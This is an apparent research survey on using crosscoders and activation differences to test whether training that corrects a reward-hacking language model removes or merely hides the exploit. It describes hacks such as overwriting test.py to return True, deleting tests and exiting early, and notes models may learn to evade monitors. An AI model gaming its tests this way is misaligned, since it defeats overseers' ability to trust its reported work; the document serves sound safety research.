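# Comparing a reward-hacking model with its corrected version: crosscoders and activation differences

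## What changes when a reward-hacking model is corrected?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a language model a high score in training without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that scores well. Developers who notice a hack usually train the model further until the hack stops. They can then examine what the further training changed by using model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models.

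Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small example of reward hacking in *Countdown-Code*. A model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target and write it to a file called solution.py. A second file, test.py, checks the answer and determines the reward, but the model can edit that file too. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sample solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. By the end, the model cheated on 96.3% of problems, almost always by replacing the check in test.py with one that returns True for any answer.

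If its developers train this model until it leaves test.py alone, behavioural tests would show it either solving the puzzles or failing at them honestly. The tests would not show whether the training removed the exploit from the network or only stopped the model from using it. If the exploit is still there, later training might lead the model to use it again.

No one appears to have published the most direct comparison, a crosscoder (a dictionary of features learned from two models at once) trained on a reward-hacking model and its corrected version. The evidence comes from related studies, which have compared base models with their chat versions, followed a hacking model through honest training with other tools, or examined one known mechanism before and after a correction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves traces that simple activation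 differences reveal. This is encouraging because correcting a single exploit is also narrow training, but removing a behaviour may not leave the same traces as teaching a subject.

### Reward hacking and the usual corrections

Reward hacking in code can be defined exactly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran each program against an incomplete set of tests, which determined the reward, and a complete set that was never used in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), familiar ways to hack the tests include deleting or modifying them, writing special cases for their inputs, and exiting early with a success status. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment because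 they need different fixes, namely rewriting the reward and closing the gap.

One common correction is to penalise runs that a monitor flags. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that examines submissions that passed their tests; any it classifies as a hack receive zero reward. Khalifa and colleagues used a milder penalty. A solved puzzle received a reward of 1, an honest failure 0 and a hack 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Hacking fell below 20%, even though a hack still received more reward than an honest failure. But they applied the penalty from the start of reinforcement learning, before hacking was fully established, so their result is as much about preventing hacking as correcting it. Training against a monitor may also teach the model to evade it, a concern behind *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During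 RL*.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on honest answers. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took models that followed planted hints to wrong answers. They fine-tuned these models on 1,000 questions containing such hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a variant in which the model revises the faulty turn in its own run and continues honestly from there.

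The remaining option is to close the loophole and continue reinforcement learning. This can be a large job. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes for leaked answers and broken tasks across 114 environment repositories during one training run. A low exploit rate after the loophole is closed is also no evidence that the model changed, because hardening the environment can lower the rate by itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without retraining. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided this problem by leaving the test function open to rewriting when they measured how often their trained models hacked.

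### Why the comparison needs three checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The starting checkpoint was saved before the model learned to exploit its reward, the hacking checkpoint after it learned the exploit but before any correction, and the patched checkpoint after training meant to stop the exploit. Comparing the starting and hacking checkpoints shows what changed as the model learned the exploit, and comparing the hacking and patched checkpoints shows whether the correction reversed those changes.

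He and colleagues' experiment has all three, although they taught the exploit with worked examples of cheating rather than through a reward. Models built to have a known fault are called model organisms. The exploit rate below is the share of questions on which the hint made the model switch to the planted wrong answer, counting only questions it got right without a hint. The patched rows show results after fine-tuning on honest answers.

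| Model | Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Starting | 26.1% | 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Hacking | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Patched | 5.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Starting | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hacking | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Patched | 3.9% | 47.4% |

After the correction, GPT-OSS-20B followed hints less often than it did before it learned to cheat. Someone with only the hacking and patched checkpoints would see hint-following drop by 64 points, but could not tell that about 44 of those points reversed the earlier training and the other 20 were new. GPT-OSS-20B also lost 12 points of ordinary accuracy and then regained nearly all of them, whereas Qwen3-4B hardly recovered. An internal comparison of the hacking and patched checkpoints will therefore pick up changes in general competence as well as changes to the exploit.

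A model that learns to reward hack may also become misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), scores for broader misalignment rose as models began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. A correction could reverse the hacking and leave some of the broader misalignment in place.

### Activations, features and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model in which this vector has 2,304 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. For example, if the stream holds (3, 4) and a layer adds (1, −2), the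 next layer receives (4, 2).

Let S, H and P stand for the activations of the starting, hacking and patched checkpoints at the same layer and token of the same text. Then

P − S = (H − S) + (P − H).

If the correction exactly undid what the exploit training did, the two terms on the right would cancel. In practice they never cancel completely, because any extra training shifts activations a little, so researchers need a way to pick out the part of the shift that concerns the exploit.

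Researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature, such as the language of a text, as a direction in activation space, and that the length of the activation along this direction gives the feature's strength. Wu and Tang found a direction for shortcuts by writing pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker pursued an easy, illegitimate solution. They subtracted the honest sentence's activation from the shortcut sentence's and averaged the differences over 60 pairs. When they scored coding runs along this direction, a randomly chosen hacking run scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking run about 97% of the time.

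They also extracted the direction separately from the starting checkpoint and from the hacking checkpoint. The two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. So training may only make the model use an existing direction more, rather than add a new one. This evidence is limited because the sentence pairs came from outside coding and could have missed a new feature specific to rewriting test functions.

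Finding features one at a time would be slow, and the features also overlap. A network seems to store more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, but three arrows of length 1 can be spaced 120 degrees apart. Each arrow then has a component of −0.5 along each of the others, so a measurement of one feature is also affected by the other two. This works tolerably as long as few features are active at once.

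A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and the strengths f₁, f₂, … are nearly all zero on any given token. One entry of the dictionary is a latent. Dumas and colleagues found a latent, in a crosscoder, with a strength of about 48 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the statement that it is in Paris, and they read it as a detector of false information.

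Such an interpretation remains a guess until someone tests it by changing the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and ablation subtracts the activation's component along it. With an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), steering at strength 2 gives (5, 4) and full ablation gives (0, 4). When Dumas and colleagues steered a chat model with latents related to refusal, it refused to help make cheese, and its reason for refusing depended on the latent. Beigi and colleagues ablated directions for judging correctness, predicting what the tests accept and reasoning about exploits. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Ordinary failures also rose, so these directions aren't specific to cheating.

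### Removal, suppression and rerouting

If correction removes the mechanism behind the exploit, the corrected model should resemble, in exploit-related respects, the model before it learned the exploit. Features that the reward-hacking training added should be absent, features it strengthened should be back at their earlier level, and relearning the exploit should take about as long as learning it the first time.

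Relearning tests need no access to the inside of the model, but their results are easy to misread. After training on 2,000 further examples of cheating, the patched GPT-OSS-20B of He and colleagues exploited hints on 35.5% of questions. This does not prove that the old exploit had survived, since the starting checkpoint had also learned to cheat from a set of 2,000 examples. Training the patched model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints raised its rate from 5.9% to 11.1%. This is stronger evidence that the exploit had survived, but the rate was still well below the starting checkpoint's 26.1%, and the model may have been drifting back towards its original habits.

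If correction suppresses reward hacking, a comparison should show the old exploit features intact, along with something new that keeps them from affecting the model's behavior. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) called such an addition a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In their synthetic settings, fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities, and a capability hidden by a wrapper returned after a few steps of relevant training.

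In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found much the same arrangement in two ordinary language models. They trained the models to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint, then examined a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, which were known to carry hints to the answer. On questions where the hint still misled a trained model, resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. For two of the four training methods, the change was mainly in layers before the heads. The heads already carried hints after pretraining, so there was no hacking checkpoint. The resetting test covered only the questions on which the training had failed.

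In a closer test of correction, Beigi and colleagues copied a model that was hacking on 40% of problems and switched the copy to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When asked directly, the copy could still recognise how a faulty program would fool the incomplete tests about as often as before. After the old reward was restored, hacking passed 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model starting from initialization. This looks like suppression, but knowing how an exploit works is not the same as being disposed to use it, and a model with equally long honest training would have been a fairer comparison than one starting from initialization.

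In rerouting, the old features become inactive and other parts of the model produce the behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of three known exploits, 85% to 91% of the remaining hacks used the one still open. This shows rerouting in behaviour, but the model could still have used the same internal route. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives a clearer internal example from outside reward hacking. It reports that after a model's weights were edited to ablate refusal, fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost behaviour. The fine-tuning scored only 0.010 on a measure of how far it had reversed the edit, so the behaviour had returned by some other path.

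If the exploit features show little activity in the corrected model, the correction may have removed the exploit, or the model may now carry it out through other features. To tell which happened, researchers have to look for features that appeared during the correction, using tasks where the exploit would still earn reward.

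## How a crosscoder compares two checkpoints

With a crosscoder, researchers can look for features that appeared or disappeared between two checkpoints without first guessing what those features are. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each latent has one strength per token, shared by both models. It also has a separate direction for each model. If the direction for one model is close to zero in length, the latent adds almost nothing to the crosscoder's reconstruction of that model's activations.

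The method comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an October 2024 Anthropic research note by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues. They used crosscoders to follow features through several layers of one model, and then to compare two models. They hoped safety reviewers could examine what had changed since the previous model, much as programmers review changes to code, but they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Later that month, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and released the trained crosscoder with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024).

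### From one text to two reconstructions

Researchers run the same text through the hacking checkpoint and the patched one, and save each token's activation at one layer. Checkpoints of one model split text into the same tokens, so the activations pair up exactly. Kissane and colleagues dropped the token that marks the start of a text, because its activation is usually far longer than the rest. They also rescaled each model's activations separately to the same average length, because otherwise a model with longer activations would tend to have longer directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues saw this in Gemma (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025), where the chat model's longer activations moved even the shared latents' scores towards the chat side.

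Let H and P again stand for the activations of the hacking and patched checkpoints at one token. The encoder computes the strength of latent j from both:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼᴴ·H + eⱼᴾ·P + cⱼ)

Here eⱼᴴ and eⱼᴾ are vectors and cⱼ is a constant, all set by training, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The decoder then rebuilds each activation from the same strengths, but with that model's own directions:

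H ≈ bᴴ + f₁d₁ᴴ + f₂d₂ᴴ + …

P ≈ bᴾ + f₁d₁ᴾ + f₂d₂ᴾ + …

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, both constants b are zero, and the dictionary has two latents. Latent 1 fires on code that runs tests, and its direction is (1, 0) in both checkpoints. Latent 2 fires on code that overwrites a test, and its direction is (0, 1) in the hacking checkpoint and (0, 0) in the patched one. If latent 1 fires with strength 3 and latent 2 with strength 4 on a token, the reconstruction is (3, 4) for the hacking checkpoint and (3, 0) for the patched one. If the actual activations are (3, 4) and (3, 1), the hacking checkpoint's reconstruction is exact and the patched checkpoint's has a squared error of 1.

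Real dictionaries are much larger. Kissane and colleagues used 16,384 latents, about seven for each of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma activation, and Minder and colleagues used 73,728. A crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, except for how it enforces sparsity.

### Two ways to keep the strengths sparse

If every latent could fire on every token, the reconstruction would be good but the latents would mean little. Lindsey and colleagues kept most strengths at zero with an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strengths:

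loss = squared error for H + squared error for P + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼᴴ‖ + ‖dⱼᴾ‖)

The double bars denote length, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example above, the sum is 3 × (1 + 1) + 4 × (1 + 0) = 10, so the loss is 1 + 10λ. The penalty has to include the lengths because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

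The formula produces exclusive latents because it adds the two lengths separately. If a latent's direction has length 1 in the hacking checkpoint, giving it a direction of length 0.1 in the patched checkpoint raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would rise to only about 1.005. The separate sum therefore penalizes a small direction in the second model about twenty times as much, and training often shrinks that direction to zero. With the joint length, no exclusive latents form, according to *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025).

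Several later studies use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising strengths or lengths. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder computes fⱼ(‖dⱼᴴ‖ + ‖dⱼᴾ‖) for every latent on every token, keeps the n × k largest values and sets the other strengths to zero. With k = 100 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 values, and some tokens may get 150 latents while others get 60. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for a token no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

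BatchTopK doesn't push short but useful directions to zero, but it is biased towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it would select a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When they ranked the latents for each model separately, they got more exclusive latents, but the number that passed their checks did not increase.

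### Comparing the two directions

The relative norm difference turns a latent's two lengths into a score from 0 to 1:

relative norm difference = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼᴾ‖ − ‖dⱼᴴ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴾ‖, ‖dⱼᴴ‖))

A latent with length 2 in the hacking checkpoint and 0.1 in the patched one scores ½ × (1 − 1.9/2) = 0.025. Minder and colleagues classify latents that score up to 0.1 as exclusive to the first model, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.9 or above as exclusive to the second.

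| Length in hacking checkpoint | Length in patched checkpoint | Relative norm difference | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Exclusive to hacking checkpoint |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | None |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Exclusive to patched checkpoint |

The second latent belongs to none of the three named classes, so anyone who looks only at those classes would miss it. A patch that weakened an exploit feature without removing it might produce a latent like this.

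Some studies instead divide the second model's length by the sum of the two lengths. This score matches the relative norm difference at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. The halved latent gets 0.33, and Kissane and colleagues treated everything from 0.3 to 0.7 on this scale as shared, so they would have counted this latent as shared. Counts of shared latents from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

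Two directions can also have the same length but point different ways. Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, is the usual measure of how closely they align. The directions (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, so their relative norm difference is 0.5, but their cosine similarity is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A latent with such directions has a single activation strength on a given text but adds a different vector in each model. A patch could in principle rotate an exploit feature's direction without changing its length, so that later layers that used to respond to it no longer do.

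In Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two directions of nearly all shared latents were closely aligned, but a few thousand latents had a very low or negative cosine. They suspected that fine-tuning had put these concepts to a new use, but did not investigate. The cosine also depends on how the crosscoder was trained. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on a single pair of models in two ways, and 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 with the L1 loss, compared with 61% with BatchTopK. A low cosine in one latent is therefore weak evidence that a patch changed it.

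Removal should leave the exploit's latents exclusive to the hacking checkpoint, while suppression should leave them shared by both checkpoints. Rerouting should give each checkpoint its own exclusive latents.

A crosscoder trained on only the hacking and patched checkpoints cannot show whether an exploit latent they share already existed in the starting checkpoint. Training a second crosscoder on the starting and hacking checkpoints does not easily solve this. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, two crosscoders learn different dictionaries, so latent 2026 in one need not correspond to latent 2026 in the other. They trained a single crosscoder on three models and scored each latent by each model's share of the total length. If the three models were the starting, hacking and patched checkpoints, a latent that arrived with the exploit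 and survived the correction would score about 0, ½ and ½, in that order. A latent present in all three would score about ⅓ for each.

### The three-peaked histogram

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the latents by relative length, they found three separate groups, with most latents shared and between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in Gemma, with about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

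The three peaks seemed to show a clean split between what fine-tuning had added, erased and left alone. The loss does not specify three groups, few latents lay between the peaks, and the pattern held for two unrelated families of models. Several latents exclusive to Sonnet's base model also fit this reading, since they represented conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later made artificial activations from factors they had designated as shared or exclusive, and a crosscoder trained on these also produced three peaks.

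Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and they described the ones they presented as cherry-picked. The number of exclusive latents also depends heavily on the loss. In the Gemma comparison by Minder and colleagues, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5, respectively.

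The peaks also depend on what kind of training separates the two models. Shi and colleagues compared two Qwen base models with versions they had trained to reason, using supervised examples or reinforcement learning. Even with the L1 loss, most latents lay near 0.5, and their number fell roughly exponentially towards both ends. A patch for reward hacking is probably closer to this training than to turning a base model into a chat assistant, so a crosscoder is likely to find few exclusive latents.

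### What a crosscoder can miss

A crosscoder of this kind covers one layer. Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 of Gemma's 26 because they expected the middle of the network to have the richest representations. If a correction changed only weights above the chosen layer, the two checkpoints would have identical activations at that layer on any text, and the crosscoder would show no difference. Nobody knows in advance which layers a correction will change, so it is safer to train crosscoders at several. This is practical for small models. For Gemma 2 2B, collecting activations took eight hours per model on an H100, and training each crosscoder then took about ten hours on one A100.

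The training objective also doesn't account for whether a difference affects behaviour, because a latent improves it only by reducing reconstruction error. Using BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a version given further reinforcement learning, and a chat model with a version trained on medical text. They found no exclusive latents in either comparison, although both training runs had some effect.

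Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a related problem in models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces error in both models and an exclusive latent in only one, so when the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including. A feature for one exploit could therefore end up in a latent that also fires on many other things.

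Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models their crosscoders captured. They added the full difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions over full replies, and 78% over nine tokens near the start of the reply. When they instead swapped in the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, they closed slightly more of the gap over full replies, so this error contained at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. This matters for reward hacking because a model may edit a test file hundreds of tokens into its work, well after the opening tokens that the crosscoder captured best.

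A correction may also change how often a model uses a feature without changing either of the feature's directions. The crosscoder computes one strength per latent from both activations, so that strength does not show which checkpoint made the latent fire. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called the swap readout. For the hacking and patched checkpoints, this would mean putting H in both of the encoder's slots and recording the strengths, then repeating this with P. The strength of latent j then depends on (eⱼᴴ + eⱼᴾ)·H in the first reading and on (eⱼᴴ + eⱼᴾ)·P in the second, so any difference between the readings comes from the activations.

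Filling only one slot is simpler but unreliable for closely related models. The activations of the two checkpoints that Yu and colleagues compared differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training determined the sum of the two encoder vectors but left their difference close to its random starting value.

Yu and colleagues used the swap readout on a small reasoning model before and after it learned from a teacher model. The latents' lengths hardly changed, and none became exclusive to the trained version. But in one run, a latent for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders a step, fired 35% less often after training. A patch could likewise make an exploit feature fire less often, and neither the relative norm difference nor the cosine would show this.

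### Choosing the text

A crosscoder can only learn features that are active in the text used to train it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a typical mixture of 100 million tokens, half from web pages and half from chat logs. Very little of such a mixture would involve a model that can edit the tests for its own code.

Suppose a latent for overwriting tests would lower the squared error by 100 wherever it fired, but fired on only one token in a million. It would lower the error by an average of 0.0001 per token, and 100 million tokens would contain only 100 examples. A latent for commas that lowered the error by 1 on every twentieth token would lower it by an average of 0.05 per token, 500 times as much. The crosscoder would probably never learn the latent for overwriting tests, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the checkpoints did not differ in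 that respect.

The text therefore has to include many tasks on which the exploit would work, such as the Countdown puzzles with an editable test.py. Minder and colleagues similarly added 39 million tokens of medical text for the medical model and 50 million tokens of reasoning for the reasoning model in their other comparisons.

The format of the text can also affect which latents a crosscoder finds. In the main comparison by Minder and colleagues, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mostly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's chat format because it often disrupted the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the replication found fewer exclusive latents, although its smaller dictionary is another likely reason. For a model that hacks while using tools, the text should keep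 the format of its tool calls and file edits.

The comparison also depends on which checkpoint wrote the text. In a run by the hacking checkpoint, the edit to test.py is already there when the patched checkpoint processes it. Both checkpoints may represent the edit as tampering, so a latent for tampering would look shared whatever the patch had changed. The tokens just before the edit are more useful, because the hacking checkpoint is about to make the edit and the patched one would do something else. Runs by the patched checkpoint contain mostly honest work, so features involved in carrying out the hack rarely fire in them. It is therefore sensible to use runs by both checkpoints and analyse them separately.

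There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. Minder and colleagues got similar results when they tested their L1 crosscoder on Gemma's own replies and on replies by other models. But the difference between a base model and a chat model shows up in almost any conversation, which may not be true of a single exploit. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) is about a different tool, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the other model's own reasoning in part of the training raised the tool's score only from 0.244 to 0.274.

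### A latent found only in the hacking checkpoint

Suppose a crosscoder trained on suitable text has a latent that fires just before a model overwrites test.py. Its direction has length 2 in the hacking checkpoint and almost 0 in the patched one. The length measures only how much the crosscoder used the latent to reconstruct a checkpoint, so the feature could still be present in the patched checkpoint's activations. In the two-number example, latent 2 had no direction in the patched checkpoint, although that checkpoint's activation still had a component of 1 along (0, 1). The sparsity penalty may have removed a weak direction (complete shrinkage), or other latents may carry the same concept (latent decoupling). Researchers can test for both with latent scaling.

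## When a latent is wrongly assigned to one model

If a latent is wrongly labeled as exclusive to the reward-hacking model, developers could believe that the patch removed an exploit that is still in the network, and stop looking for it.

Minder and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in a paper released in April 2025 and published at NeurIPS later that year. They mostly examined latents that seemed to be new in a chat model. In their main experiment, about two thirds of the supposedly new latents found with the L1 loss were substantially present in the base model too.

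### How the penalty deletes a weak feature

Take a feature that has the same direction, of length 1, in both checkpoints. Whenever it is active, its strength is 1.0 in the hacking checkpoint and 0.2 in the patched one, so the correction weakened it to a fifth but did not remove it. Let a and b be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, meaning its strength times the length of its direction for each checkpoint. With λ = 0.4 and nothing else active, the L1 loss is

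loss = (1.0 − a)² + (0.2 − b)² + 0.4(a + b)

Training can adjust a and b independently because the latent has a separate direction for each checkpoint. The slope of the loss with respect to a is −2(1.0 − a) + 0.4, which is zero at a = 0.8. The slope with respect to b is −2(0.2 − b) + 0.4, which is zero at b = 0. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs the feature with strength 0.8 in the hacking checkpoint and leaves it out of the patched one. The relative norm difference is 0, the same value it would have if the correction had deleted the feature.

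In this simple setting, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every contribution and sets any contribution smaller than λ/2 to zero. Here λ/2 is 0.2, so the penalty removes a fifth of the strong version of the feature and all of the weak one. Wright and Sharkey derived this effect for ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), before crosscoders existed. In five of the six layers they tested in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, the reconstructions were only 84% to 89% as long as the real activations. In an ordinary SAE, the effect makes features look weaker than they are. In a crosscoder, it can also change which model a feature seems to belong to, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

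The missing 0.2 is still in the patched checkpoint's activation. It can be found in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reproduce.

Removing the penalty would not entirely solve the labelling problem in this example. The best contributions would then be 1.0 and 0.2, giving a relative norm difference of ½ × (1 − 0.8/1.0) = 0.1, which still falls within the exclusive class. Even with an accurate crosscoder, a feature that kept a fifth of its strength can be labelled exclusive.

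### Two latents for one concept

The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both checkpoints. Minder and colleagues illustrate it with a toy case, adapted here to a patch. Both checkpoints represent the concept "this test is easy to fool" with the same direction, of length 1, and at strength 3 when it is active. The concept is active in both checkpoints on some tokens, only in the hacking checkpoint on others, and only in the patched one on the rest.

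The most informative dictionary would have three latents for this concept: a shared one for tokens where both checkpoints represent it, and an exclusive one per checkpoint for tokens where only that checkpoint does. But an L1 crosscoder can learn just two latents instead. One is exclusive to the hacking checkpoint and fires whenever that checkpoint represents the concept, and the other does the same for the patched checkpoint.

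| Tokens where the concept appears in | Three latents: number active | Three latents: penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints | 1 | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 | 2 | 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 |
| Hacking checkpoint only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Patched checkpoint only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

(The penalties omit the common factor λ.) Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and their penalties are equal in every row. The L1 loss therefore does not favor the informative dictionary, and the two-latent version also leaves room for another latent. Anyone who classified the two latents by direction length would conclude that the correction had removed one concept and added another.

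BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so the extra latent in the top row takes a place that another latent could have used. BatchTopK therefore favours the three-latent dictionary, as long as there is room for the third latent.

Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They compared the chat directions of chat-exclusive latents with the base directions of base-exclusive latents, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they measured how often one latent fired strongly while the other was weak or silent. Some pairs overlapped a good deal, as in the top row of the table, but about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired together. These last pairs partly reflect a real difference, since the two models seem to use one concept in different places, but it would be a mistake to count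 it as two concepts. They found no similar matches for the chat-exclusive latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling measures how much of a latent is present in a checkpoint's activations, regardless of the length of the latent's direction in the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues adapted it from a fix that Wright and Sharkey tried for SAEs, which fits an extra scaling factor for each latent without the sparsity penalty. Their formulas are for latents exclusive to the later model. The formulas below swap the two models, because the latents of most interest after a patch are those that seem to have disappeared.

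Take a latent j that looks exclusive to the hacking checkpoint. On token i it has strength fᵢ, its hacking direction is d, and the patched checkpoint's activation is Pᵢ. The least-squares problem is to find the multiple β that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to the patched activations:

βᴾ = the value of β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − Pᵢ‖²

Expanding the square gives β²‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d·Pᵢ), plus a term that does not depend on β. Setting the slope to zero gives

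βᴾ = Σᵢ fᵢ (d·Pᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

Replacing Pᵢ with the hacking checkpoint's activations gives βᴴ, and the total ratio is βᴾ/βᴴ. A ratio near 0 means the patched checkpoint contains little of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means both checkpoints contain it about equally. The comparison with βᴴ is needed because a feature absent from the patched checkpoint can still have a βᴾ above zero if another feature points partly in the same direction.

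The total ratio shows that a label is wrong but not why. To find the cause, researchers split each activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, then repeat the calculation on each part. If complete shrinkage caused the wrong label, the latent should appear in the patched checkpoint's error and raise the error ratio. If latent decoupling caused it, other latents have rebuilt the latent, so it should appear in the reconstruction and raise the reconstruction ratio.

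In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.8 to the hacking checkpoint's reconstruction. If its direction has length 1, then βᴾ = (0.8 × 0.2)/0.8² = 0.25 and βᴴ = (0.8 × 1.0)/0.8² = 1.25, so the total ratio is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The reconstructions are 0 in the patched checkpoint and 0.8 in the hacking checkpoint, so the reconstruction ratio is 0. The error is 0.2 in both, so the error ratio is 1. The feature that looked deleted is therefore still in the patched checkpoint at a fifth of its original strength, but the crosscoder's reconstruction leaves it out, so all of it is in the error. If the correction had removed the feature, all three ratios would be 0.

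The error ratio is 1 only when it is calculated from the plain error. In their experiments, Minder and colleagues first took the tested latent out of the reconstruction, so that everything it explains counted as error. If the latent stayed in and the crosscoder reconstructed it well in both models, the ratio would be between two tiny numbers. With the latent taken out, the example's errors are 1.0 and 0.2, so the error ratio is also 0.2. The table gives all four calculations, along with a decoupled feature that has strength 1.0 in both checkpoints on exactly the same tokens.

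| Part of the activation | Shrunk feature | Decoupled feature | Removed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error with the latent taken out | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as genuinely exclusive if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio, calculated with the latent removed, was below 0.2. The shrunk feature in the example has an error ratio of exactly 0.2, so it just fails. A feature that kept 15% of its strength would pass. These limits make sense for listing what is characteristic of a chat model, but they are loose for deciding whether a dangerous behaviour is gone. For a patch, it would be better to report the ratios themselves.

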